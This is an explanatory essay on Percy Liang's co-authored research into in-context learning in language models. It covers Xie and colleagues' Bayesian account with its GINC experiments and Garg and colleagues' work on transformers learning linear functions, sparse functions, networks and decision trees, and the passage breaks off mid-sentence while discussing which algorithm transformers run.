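# Percy Liang's Work on In-Context Learning: Implicit Bayesian Inference and Simple Function Classes

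## What in-context learning is and why Liang's group studied it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. To translate a French word into English, for example, a user can type two other French words with their translations, add the new word and let the model continue. The ability drew wide attention in 2020, when OpenAI described its language model GPT-3. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, co-wrote two influential papers that try to explain it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the model infers the concept that the examples share, from among those in its training data. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can be trained to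 work out mathematical functions that it did not see in training from examples in the prompt.

### Language models, pretraining and prompts

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The notes for the opening lecture of Stanford CS324, which Liang gave in January 2022, illustrate this with a vocabulary of five words. A model might give "the mouse ate the cheese" a probability of 0.02, "the cheese ate the mouse" 0.01, and "mouse the the cheese ate" only 0.0001. The model needs some grammar to give the scrambled sentence such a low probability, and some knowledge of the world to give the first sentence a higher probability than the second.

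The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. So a model that can predict the next token can also generate text by picking a token, appending it and predicting again. The text a user gives the model to continue is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion.

Most large language models compute these predictions with a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and performs a very large number of matrix multiplications to produce a probability for every possible next token. The adjustable numbers in those matrices are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, as Liang explained in *The future of AI Chat*, an episode of a Stanford Engineering podcast. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous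 body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. To show why this teaches the model so much, Liang gave the example of "Stanford was founded in", which is hard to finish correctly without knowing something about Stanford.

After pretraining, a model can process a prompt and produce the next token without changing its weights. It does this in a forward pass, a single run through the network.

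To show what can happen within that pass, Xie and colleagues use a prompt made up of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The word "nationality" is not in the prompt, and "Marie Curie was" on its own could just as well lead to "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", so only the two finished lines indicate which kind of answer belongs there.

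### What GPT-3 showed in 2020

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it. They trained it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which produced a separate set of weights for each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) skipped fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets with its weights frozen. In the zero-shot condition, the model got only an instruction in plain language. In the one-shot condition it got a single worked example, and in the few-shot condition it got as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens it could read at once, typically 10 to 100.

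On TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score beat fine-tuned systems that, like GPT-3, answered without looking anything up. The team also trained seven smaller models, down to 125 million parameters, and found that the gap between scores with no examples and scores with many was often wider for larger models. On a toy task of removing random symbols from inside a word, the larger models gained much more from each added example. But GPT-3 struggled with ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and with some reading-comprehension datasets.

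GPT-3 earned most of its TriviaQA score with no examples, and the 64 examples in the few-shot prompt added about seven points. Those examples can hardly have taught GPT-3 the answers to other trivia questions. They more likely showed it what sort of answer was wanted.

A case in the Stanford CS324 notes fits that reading. Asked only where Stanford University is, GPT-3 replied with a full sentence placing it in California. When the same question came after two worked examples, which paired MIT with "Cambridge" and the University of Washington with "Seattle", it replied only "Stanford". The examples changed the form of the answer and its level of detail, but the fact itself must have come from pretraining.

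### Why it puzzled researchers

By 2020, meta-learning researchers had spent years building models that learn from a handful of examples, but they had trained those models for that purpose. GPT-3 was not trained to learn from examples, as a post on the Stanford AI Lab blog points out. It was trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text.

Prompts full of examples also differ from ordinary text. An encyclopedia biography gives a person's name, then their nationality, and then perhaps their occupation. In the prompt about Einstein and Gandhi, the word "German" is followed directly by "Mahatma Gandhi", which hardly ever happens in real documents. Xie and colleagues stress this mismatch. Such a prompt is very improbable given the model's training data, so one might expect the model's predictions to suffer.

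In-context learning was hard to study because the training text was a huge, messy scrape of the web and the ability seemed to need very large models. No one could say which property of the data was responsible. In both of the papers Liang co-wrote, the researchers avoid these problems by training small models on artificial data whose every property they control.

### Prior, posterior and prediction: a worked example

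Xie and colleagues propose an explanation of in-context learning based on Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A made-up example with small numbers is enough to introduce its terms.

Suppose a model's training text consists only of biographies and staff directories, and four in five documents are directories. In a biography, a name and the word "was" are followed by a nationality 80% of the time and an occupation 20% of the time. In a directory, the figures are reversed.

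Before the model has read anything, the prior probability that the text is a biography is 0.2. It then reads "Albert Einstein was German". To update the probabilities, we multiply the prior of each kind of text by the probability that such a text would produce a nationality. This gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for biographies and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for directories. Rescaling these to add up to one gives each kind of text a posterior probability of 0.5. Repeating the calculation from 0.5 after the model reads "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" raises the probability of a biography to 0.8.

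The text could still be of either kind, so the best prediction for what follows "Marie Curie was" is an average of the predictions for both kinds, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The probability of a nationality is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This kind of average is called the posterior predictive distribution.

| Examples read | Probability of a biography | Probability that a nationality comes next |
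|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Xie and colleagues write the general case in the same way, with "concept" in place of "kind of text":

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The integral replaces the example's two-term sum because there may be infinitely many concepts. The factor p(concept | prompt) is the posterior. If it concentrates on a single concept as the examples accumulate, the model ends up predicting as though it had been told the task.

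None of this requires the weights to change. A network with fixed weights that predicts this mixture of biographies and directories as well as possible would put the chance of a nationality at 0.32 with no examples, 0.50 with one and 0.68 with two, because those are the correct probabilities for such text. It would seem to be learning from the prompt, though it was trained only to predict the next word. This makes in-context learning much less mysterious, provided that real text and real transformers are enough like the toy case.

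### What drew Liang to the subject

Liang was skeptical of large language models at first. He had worked on semantic parsing, which translates sentences into formal queries that a computer can execute, and then on adversarial tests, which expose how easily a high-scoring system breaks. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had impressed him mainly because benchmark numbers kept going up. In a June 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast, he told his Stanford colleague Chris Potts that "what really did it for GPT-3 was the in-context learning", together with how general-purpose the model was. He added that he "would not have started a center based on BERT", referring to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which he had started with colleagues in 2021 and was then running.

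He gave a fuller reason in *What is the role of academia in modern AI research?* (2023), an episode of the podcast No Priors. He said he was shocked less by what GPT-3 could do than by how it had come about. Nobody had coded in-context learning into the model, yet it could infer the task on the fly, though not with complete reliability. He thought the idea of a "task", which had been central to AI research, was beginning to dissolve. Liang also said that much of academia's role had shifted from getting systems to work to understanding why they work, since companies with enough data and computing power could do the former themselves.

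In the same conversation, according to the No Priors transcript, he recalled that the first language models he trained were hidden Markov models. In these models, an unseen state changes step by step and emits a word each time. He had been excited to see them separate city names from days of the week without anyone labelling either. The paper with Xie uses hidden Markov models to generate its artificial training text.

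In *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024), an interview published by the AI company Imbue, Liang describes the change as a choice between two kinds of work. GPT-3 "just blew my socks off", he said. He said he could have kept breaking such systems in all sorts of ways, but decided it was more worthwhile to understand them, use them and study their effects on society. These recollections date from two to four years after the event, and they are consistent with each other.

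Liang made a remark on the CS224U Podcast that bears directly on the scientific question, though he and Potts were discussing what the provider of a model can promise its customers. He said ordinary software is easier to describe, because the user of a language model can invent a task that nobody has ever tried, and GPT-3 would probably do something with it. GPT-3 might do the task incorrectly, so the remark is not evidence that models master new tasks. But the question matters in practice because users can invent tasks without limit, and no list of tested abilities will ever cover them all.

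### Who wrote what

"Liang's theory of in-context learning" is shorthand for work that other people led. Sang Michael Xie is first author on the Bayesian paper, followed by Aditi Raghunathan, Liang and Tengyu Ma. They presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. Shivam Garg and Dimitris Tsipras share first authorship of the function-learning paper, with Liang and Gregory Valiant as co-authors. All seven researchers were at Stanford, and only Liang worked on both papers.

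He has also taught the two topics together in a guest talk. According to *Week 9, Lecture 2*, a student's brief notes on the talk, he began with the functions that transformers can learn from a prompt, then turned to Bayesian inference as an answer to what in-context learning is. The notes contrast standard learning, which makes small corrections to the weights, with in-context learning, which they describe as computing a posterior.

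### Selecting a task or learning one

Still, the two papers start from different views of what a prompt does. In the Stanford AI Lab blog's summary of the Bayesian account, the examples help the model "locate" a concept it acquired in pretraining. Garg and colleagues open by asking how far models can learn new tasks from examples alone, as opposed to "indexing into a vast set of known tasks from the training data".

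In a footnote, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI explain that they chose their terms to stay neutral on whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern it has seen before.

Everyday prompts do little to settle the question. A model that completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" was almost certainly trained on many texts that state this fact, and a model that translates "chien" as "dog" was trained on plenty of French beside its English translation. We would expect both to succeed on either view.

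The toy calculation shows how the two views differ on whether a prompt selects a task the model already knows or teaches it a new one. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so a kind of text with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero no matter how many examples the prompt contains. If a model's prior covers only the tasks it met in pretraining, a prompt can only pick out one of those tasks. For a prompt to do more, the model must have learned something broader in pretraining, such as a general procedure for fitting a rule to examples.

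## In-context learning as inferring a hidden concept

The toy calculation with biographies and directories left out the main difficulty by treating a prompt as ordinary text. A string of examples is very improbable as ordinary text, and Bayes's rule doesn't guarantee good answers when the evidence comes from a different source than the model assumes. Xie and colleagues defined an artificial data source simple enough to prove when the inference still works. They then trained small models on data from that source to test whether real networks behave as the theory predicts.

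### How a document is made

Each training document in this setup starts with a concept θ, drawn at random from a prior p(θ). The concept stays the same throughout the document and sets the probabilities of moving between states in a hidden Markov model (HMM), whose states emit the document's tokens.

In GINC, the synthetic dataset that Xie and colleagues made for their experiments, each state pairs an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality. A table of ten entities by ten properties lists the token for each pair. The entity has at least a 90% chance of staying the same at each step, while the property changes quickly, in a pattern that depends on the concept. For example, the concept might determine whether a nationality or an occupation usually follows a name. The actual tokens are meaningless strings such as "aw", so a model cannot draw on outside knowledge.

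To predict such a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the preceding tokens, because the concept determines what tends to come next.

### How a prompt differs from a document

Each prompt is also generated from a concept, the prompt concept θ*. For each example, Xie and colleagues draw a new starting state, generate k tokens from the HMM for θ* and add a delimiter, such as a line break. The first k−1 tokens are the input and the last is the output. The prompt consists of n examples followed by a test input without its output.

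Every step within an example follows the prompt concept, but the state jumps to a new starting point between examples, as when "Mahatma Gandhi" follows "German". Each added example provides more evidence about the concept but also introduces another unnatural jump. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the classic result on how Bayesian inference converges on the truth, does not cover this case because it typically assumes that the observations are independent or come from the distribution the model expects.

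### How the wrong concepts drop out

The proof assumes that the trained model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly. The model's answer is then the most probable output under the posterior predictive distribution, the average over concepts from the first section. Applying Bayes's rule and dividing by p(prompt | θ*), a constant that leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, gives:

p(output | prompt) ∝ ∫ p(output | prompt, θ) · exp(n · r_n(θ)) · p(θ) dθ

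r_n(θ) = (1/n) · log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

The quantity r_n measures, per example, how well a rival concept θ accounts for the prompt compared with the right concept θ*. For θ* itself, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the factor exp(n · r_n) is 1 for any number of examples. For a rival whose r_n settles at −0.5, the factor is exp(−0.5n), which shrinks towards zero as examples are added. The average therefore comes to depend only on θ*.

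The hard part is showing that r_n settles below zero. The hidden state carries over from one example to the next, so the examples are not independent under the pretraining distribution. If they were, r_n would be little more than an average over them, and the law of large numbers would apply. Xie and colleagues handle this dependence with the delimiter. Only certain hidden states emit it, so a delimiter roughly identifies the HMM's current hidden state, whatever came before. This lets them treat the examples as independent, with a bounded error for each one.

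### Signal against noise

The theorem measures evidence by KL divergence, the average of log [p(x)/q(x)] when x comes from p. The larger it is, the easier it is to tell data from p apart from data from q. In the toy example, a nationality is four times as probable in a biography as in a directory, and an occupation is a quarter as probable. Biographies give a nationality 80% of the time and an occupation 20% of the time, so the divergence is 0.8 × log 4 − 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.83 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. On average, each example from a biography adds this amount to the log odds that the text is a biography.

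Xie and colleagues call the prompt concept distinguishable if the following holds for every rival θ:

KL_1(θ*‖θ) + … + KL_k(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Each term on the left compares the prompt distribution of one token in an example with the rival's prediction for that token, given the tokens before it. The sum of these terms is the signal in one example. The terms on the right bound the error the jumps introduce. The start error is large if some starting states are very rare in ordinary documents, and the delimiter error is large if delimiters can be much more common under a rival than under the prompt concept.

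Theorem 1 assumes that θ* is distinguishable and that examples start in roughly the states that follow a delimiter in ordinary documents. Under these conditions, as the number of examples goes to infinity, the model's top answer converges to the right one and its error rate falls to the lowest any predictor could reach.

Suppose each example has a signal of 1.5 nats and the errors total 1.0. Then r_n has a limit of at most −0.5, and after ten examples another concept with the same prior as θ* has at most about e^−5, or 0.7%, of θ*'s weight. If the signal is only 0.8, the bound on r_n is +0.2 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Learning may still succeed, because the error terms describe the worst case. In GINC, which has 100 hidden states, the rarest starting state has a probability of at most 0.01, so the start error term alone is at least log 100, or 4.6 nats, though the actual error could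 be much smaller.

Longer examples help because the signal grows with every token while the errors stay the same. If a five-token example carries 0.8 nats, a ten-token example with the same information per token carries 1.6, which is enough to satisfy the condition.

The 0.7% figure is approximate because the theorem concerns infinitely many examples. With finitely many, the proof's bound also includes a fixed term for the test input. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.001, that term is at least 14 nats. At a net gain of 0.5 nats per example, the bound would not be useful until about the 28th example. So the theorem explains why more examples should eventually help, but it does little to explain why two or three are often enough.

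### When two concepts are too similar

Some rivals may be too close to θ* to satisfy the condition, especially if concepts vary continuously, and Theorems 2 and 3 cover this case. A rival that fails the condition has a total divergence over the k tokens no greater than the fixed error, so its average divergence per token is small when k is large. With an error of 1.0 and examples of 11 tokens, the divergence averages at most 0.1 nats per token over the last ten. Such a rival makes nearly the same predictions as θ*, so a model that confuses the two predicts almost as well.

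The task tests only the last token, and another concept could match θ* on every token but that one. Theorem 2 rules this out by assuming that predictions change smoothly with the concept. Theorem 3 drops that assumption but lets the test input vary in length, so the score averages over positions. In both theorems, the bound on the excess error shrinks roughly as 1/k.

Xie and colleagues also tested longer examples on GPT-3, using LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage. With five short examples it scored 69.8%, and with five examples about twice as long it scored 70.7%, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, so a longer prompt alone did not help. Ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but a gain of less than one point on one dataset is weak support.

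### What small models did on GINC

GINC has five equally likely concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Xie and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates an internal memory. They tested the models on prompts of 0 to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the most probable output, so a perfect score was possible.

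Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts, even though the starting states of the prompts may not have met the theorem's requirement. The table gives the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, averaged over five training runs. The loss measures how badly a model predicts new documents, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining loss on new documents | In-context accuracy |
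|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues note that the two larger transformers have the same loss but different accuracy, which suggests that size helps in a way the loss does not reflect. The evidence for this is thin, since the intervals overlap and the gap disappears at a vocabulary of 150. The LSTM is better evidence that loss does not fully explain accuracy. Its loss was slightly worse than that of the larger transformers, yet its accuracy was more than ten points higher with a fraction of their parameters. The researchers suggest that LSTMs may do well here because they resemble HMMs.

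A larger vocabulary made the task easier, and the 4-layer transformer reached 92.8% accuracy with 150 tokens. With only 50 tokens for 100 hidden states, many states share a token, so the model has to infer the current state as well as the concept.

The order of the examples also affected accuracy. Xie and colleagues tested the 4-layer transformer on all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points within a set. Some variation is compatible with exact inference, because in an HMM each example affects the state in which the next begins. In another version of the dataset, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered as more were added. The researchers suspect that the unnatural jumps between examples lower accuracy until there is enough evidence to outweigh them.

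They then changed the training data to find out what in-context learning depends on. A 4-layer transformer trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples in the prompt. In-context learning also failed when the training documents had random transitions, even though the model then saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. So the documents had to be consistent within themselves as well as different from one another.

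Finally, they tested the transformer on prompts from five new random concepts, and in-context learning failed again. A model that could only choose among the concepts in its pretraining data would fail in this way. But this transformer was the weakest of the four models, and its pretraining data contained only five concepts, which did little to push it toward learning anything more general.

### Whether a good fit is enough

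The theorems describe a model that has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports that Gabriel Poesia found the account convincing but raised an objection. He argued that an ideal Bayesian predictor would learn in context and reach the best possible score, but it does not follow that every model with that score behaves like the ideal predictor.

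Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this worry in *Position*. They start from Xie and colleagues' mixture of HMMs and change its predictions only for certain sequences that end in a prompt of n examples, swapping the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. The changed model answers those prompts wrongly, but they are so rare that its KL divergence from the original is small and shrinks to zero as the prompts get longer. So a model can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original and still fail at in-context learning on long enough prompts.

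The construction shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce one. Reizinger and colleagues accept that real language models learn in context. They conclude that the explanation must lie partly in the kinds of solution the network and its training favour, which cannot be determined from the pretraining loss.

In a simpler experiment, they trained a transformer on strings with a number of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave it openings that broke the pattern, such as "abaa". It still finished with equal numbers of each letter in 43.7% of cases. Two other models, trained with an extra penalty that either encouraged or discouraged equal counts, reached the same loss on ordinary strings but had very different success rates on the broken ones. The LSTM's lead on GINC also suggests that training loss alone doesn't determine how well a model handles prompts unlike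 its training data.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how close trained transformers come to an ideal Bayesian predictor, which knows how the sequences are generated but not the particular probabilities behind the sequence it is reading. In one test, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other, and the assignment of symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. They measured extra loss compared with a predictor that knows everything about the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal Bayesian predictor's extra loss was 0.038 bits per token, and that of eight-layer transformers with more training was 0.040. Two-layer transformers lost about 0.14 bits, slightly more than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs.

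Another of their tests is closer to GINC because the model had to infer which of three families of sources a sequence came from. After four tokens, four-layer transformers were within about 0.005 bits of the ideal.

These results make the assumption of a near-perfect fit much more plausible for small, well-defined sources, provided the model has enough layers and training. However, the largest model had 26 million parameters, and the sequences were not prompts made of separate examples. Feder and Urbanke also caution that a model can match the ideal predictor's loss without computing a posterior.

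### Prompts from outside the family

The theorems also assume that the prompt concept is one of those behind the training documents. According to The Gradient, Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge and senior author of the paper with Reizinger, objected that this ties the task very closely to the training data. He also thought that the task is more like sequence completion than classification. In GINC, the "output" is the next token of a sequence that the HMM could have produced. By contrast, a user who asks for film reviews to be marked "Positive" or "Negative" wants a word that seldom comes right after a review in ordinary text.

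An undated online note, *A Research Question*, illustrates what can go wrong outside the family. Suppose a model trains on sequences of two symbols in which the first makes up either one third or two thirds of the tokens, and then reads a sequence in which it makes up half. An exact Bayesian predictor doubles the odds of "two thirds" each time the first symbol appears and halves them each time the second does. After 100 tokens split 55 to 45, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, and it predicts the first symbol with a probability of almost two thirds, although the true probability is one half. Weighting the two concepts equally would have given the right answer, but Bayes's rule puts almost all the weight on one of them.

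Training does not determine what a transformer will do in such a case, and experiments have given conflicting results. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64 symbols, each standing for a fixed pair, then shuffled the symbols. In theory, an ideal predictor that still used the old meanings would have a loss of about 2.237 bits per token, however long the sequence. The transformer's loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309, so it failed almost exactly as a Bayesian predictor would. But in small experiments reported in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found that transformers were less prone than exact inference to settle on a single concept, which can be an advantage when no single concept is right.

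Large models do not seem as narrow as the small GINC transformer. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025), they often predict HMM sequences nearly as well as the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for inferring hidden states, even though the algorithm is given the true probabilities. Those particular HMMs are unlikely to have been in the models' training text.

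Xie and colleagues suggest extending the theory by building concepts out of parts. If a concept combines a topic with a format, a model that has learned 100 of each could recognise 10,000 combinations, including many that it never saw together. The Stanford AI Lab blog post applies this idea to an odd task that GPT-3 learned almost perfectly from examples, where sports were labelled as animals and vegetables as sports. Hardly any text uses such labels, but swapping labels is a general operation that a model could have picked up elsewhere and combined with what it had learned about sports and vegetables. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) bases its account on composition, in contrast to selecting one type of text, such as biographies or tweets. The account relies on ordinary language often repeating the same operation on different things.

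Building concepts from parts makes the family of concepts much larger, but it leaves open where the prior for new combinations comes from. Ujváry and colleagues found that transformers could combine familiar parts correctly even on prompts that were impossible under every concept in the training data, which left the posterior undefined. Bayes's rule with a prior taken only from that data cannot produce such answers. If the models are Bayesian in these cases, part of their prior must come from the network's design and training.

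## In-context learning as learning a function from examples

The GINC transformer that failed on new concepts was trained on only five, whereas Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on 32 million random functions and tested it on new ones. They also trained it directly to learn from examples, while GPT-3 acquired that ability as a by-product of its training. Their results therefore show what a transformer can do in a forward pass, which may differ from what a language model does with a prompt.

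### The definition and the training

A function class is a set of functions of one kind, such as all linear functions of 20 variables. To make a prompt, Garg and colleagues draw a function f at random from the class, draw some random inputs, and list each input with its output. A new input, the query, comes last:

P = (x_1, f(x_1), …, x_k, f(x_k), x_query)

A model M learns the class in context, up to an error ε, if

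E_P [ ℓ( M(P), f(x_query) ) ] ≤ ε

Here ℓ measures prediction error, such as squared error, and E_P is the average over random prompts. Because the definition uses an average, a model can meet it and still do badly on a few unusual functions. Any result also depends on how the functions and inputs were drawn.

The definition does not mention training. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that even an ordinary statistical method can count as an in-context learner, since it takes in examples and returns a prediction. The transformer is unusual in that it acquires its method by training on many prompts.

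That training adjusts the weights to minimise

E_P [ (1/(k+1)) · Σ ℓ( M(P^i), f(x_{i+1}) ) ], summed over i = 0, …, k

where P^i consists of the first i examples and the next input. The model has to predict the first output with no examples, the second with one, and so on. A transformer can make all these predictions in one forward pass, because its output at each position depends only on what came before.

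Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with 9.5 million parameters from random weights, using vectors of numbers and no text. Training ran for 500,000 steps, with 64 new prompts at each step. For functions of 20 variables, this took about seven hours on one graphics card.

Liang and his coauthors began training with inputs that varied in only five dimensions and added a dimension every 2,000 steps. Without this curriculum, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply. With 50 dimensions and no curriculum, it hardly fell in 500,000 steps. In 20 dimensions, the curriculum mainly sped up training and made little difference to the final accuracy.

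### Least squares and the best guess

The main experiments use linear functions, f(x) = w·x, where w is a list of weights, one for each input variable. These weights belong to the function and are separate from the transformer's own. The standard way to find them is least squares, which Legendre first published and Gauss later justified, as Yao, Jia and colleagues recount in *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026). It chooses the w that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples. If the rows of a matrix X are the inputs and y lists the outputs, the solution is

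w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

With fewer examples than variables, XᵀX has no inverse and many values of w fit the examples perfectly. The usual choice is the shortest w.

Suppose a linear function of two variables has weights w = (2, −1). The first example has input (1, 0) and output 2, which determines the first weight but gives no information about the second. Since the second weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the best guess for it is 0. The prediction for the query (3, 4) is then 2 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 6. A second example, with input (0, 1) and output −1, determines the second weight, and the prediction becomes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, which is correct.

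In 20 dimensions, each random example fixes w in one more direction. If we scale the error so that always predicting 0 gives an error of 1, the average error of least squares falls linearly from 1 with no examples to 0.5 with 10 and 0 with 20.

Garg and colleagues' transformer followed this line closely. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The outputs were typically about 4.5 in size, and an error of 0.0006 means the predictions were typically off by about 0.11. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the nearest examples, did far worse.

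The team also tested the model with too few examples. They moved the query slightly and measured how the prediction changed, which shows the weights the model was effectively using. These weights pointed almost exactly in the direction of the part of w that the examples had revealed. In the two-dimensional case, that corresponds to answering 6 after the first example.

### Why memorisation does not explain it

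The model could not have relied on having seen a similar prompt, because each prompt had 40 inputs of 20 random numbers, or 800 in total. Storing the weight vectors from training and picking the one that best fitted the examples would not explain its accuracy either. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of 32 million random vectors would give an average error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the model's error.

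They then trained a model on only 10,000 different weight vectors, with new inputs each time. The best stored vector would now give an error of about 0.5, yet the model did almost as well as the original. Even 1,000 vectors were enough for some in-context learning.

This rules out picking a single stored function. A model could still combine stored functions, since 20 of them are generally enough to build any other. But finding the right combination is as hard as fitting the linear function directly, so the model would be learning the function from the examples.

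### Prompts unlike those in training

A model that had learned least squares exactly would also work on inputs of a different size or shape. Garg and colleagues tested their model on such inputs without training it further. The table gives the error after 40 examples in cases where least squares would have an error of 0.

| Change to the prompt | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs vary in only 10 of the 20 dimensions | 0.00057 |
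| Query has different signs from the examples | 0.004 |
| Function's weights multiplied by 3 | 0.028 |
| Inputs multiplied by 2 | 0.043 |
| Inputs divided by 3 | 0.30 |
| Inputs multiplied by 3 | 0.58 |

In the third row, all the example inputs had the same pattern of plus and minus signs, and the query usually had a different one. The model's error was about seven times the usual figure, although Garg and colleagues describe the model as unaffected. The error was still small, which is good evidence that the model does not work by looking for similar examples.

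The scaling results show a clearer limit, which is that the model had difficulty mainly with inputs outside the range it had trained on. Tripling either the weights or the inputs triples the outputs, but the model performed much better with tripled weights than with tripled inputs.

The model also had trouble when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. It matched least squares for the first ten examples, but then its error stopped falling. When the team added noise to the outputs, the model behaved much like least squares, including a temporary rise in error around 20 examples. Larger models generally did better on changed prompts, though not when the inputs were rescaled. The model had learned a method that works on many new prompts, but the method was an approximation suited to its training data.

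### Sparse functions, networks and trees

Garg and colleagues also trained separate transformers on three harder function classes, again with 20 input variables. In the first, only three of the 20 weights were non-zero. After ten examples, plain least squares would still have an error of about 0.5 because it does not use this fact. The transformer's error was 0.09, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a standard method that favours solutions with few non-zero weights.

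The second class consisted of small neural networks with 100 hidden units. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.17, the same as that of a small network of the same design trained on those examples for 5,000 steps. The transformer did this in one forward pass, though only after its own long training.

The same transformer could learn linear functions, which it had not explicitly trained on. Its error was 0.05 after 50 examples and 0.01 after 100. This is less surprising given that two hidden units are enough to represent a linear function exactly. However, random networks of this kind are rarely linear, so the model still had to handle very unusual cases.

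The last class was decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path through a tree had four questions, each about whether a particular input variable was positive, and ended at a stored number, which was the tree's output. There are 20^15, or about 3 × 10^19, ways to assign variables to the 15 questions in a tree, so training could have covered only a tiny fraction of them.

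After 100 examples, the transformer had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees, had an error of 0.62, and a greedy method that builds a single tree one question at a time had an error of 0.80. Neither method had been given the information that only the signs of the inputs mattered. When the team gave them only the signs, their errors fell to 0.31 and 0.50, respectively.

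The transformer still outperformed the other methods by a wide margin, but unlike them, it had trained on millions of trees from exactly this distribution, so it could have learned how deep the trees were and how their values were spread. The result shows that training can produce an effective specialised method where researchers do not know the best one, but not that the transformer is better at learning trees in general. Garg and colleagues suggest that people might extract new algorithms from such models.

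The ability does not depend on the GPT design either. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) reports comparable results on linear functions, trees and networks for a model trained to fill in hidden outputs.

### Which algorithm the model runs

Garg and colleagues showed that a transformer can match least squares, but they did not work out how. An early proposal was that it runs gradient descent, the method that researchers use to train neural networks, on the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent starts from a guess for w and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting from w = 0, one step gives

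w = c · (y_1 x_1 + … + y_k x_k)

where c sets the size of the step. The prediction for a query is then

c · [ y_1 (x_1 · x_query) + … + y_k (x_k · x_query) ]

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, noticed that attention can compute this sum. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. It scores each earlier position against the current one, then adds up the contents of those positions, weighted by their scores. Here the score is the product x_i · x_query, and the contents are the outputs y_i. The match is exact for linear attention, which omits softmax, a step that rescales the scores.

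In the two-dimensional example, the products with the query (3, 4) are 3 and 4. With c = 1, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so one step is enough. This works only because the two inputs are at right angles and have length 1. If the second input is (1, 1), with output 1, the same step gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 13 instead of 2, and more steps are needed to correct for the overlap between the inputs.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention and found that, after a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent on inputs outside the training range. This is strong evidence that this small model learns in context by gradient descent. Models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and a variant of gradient descent that also reshapes the inputs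 at each step described them well.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared full transformers with several standard methods on problems with eight variables. One of the co-authors was Tengyu Ma, who also worked on the Bayesian paper with Liang. The method that fitted best changed with the number of layers:

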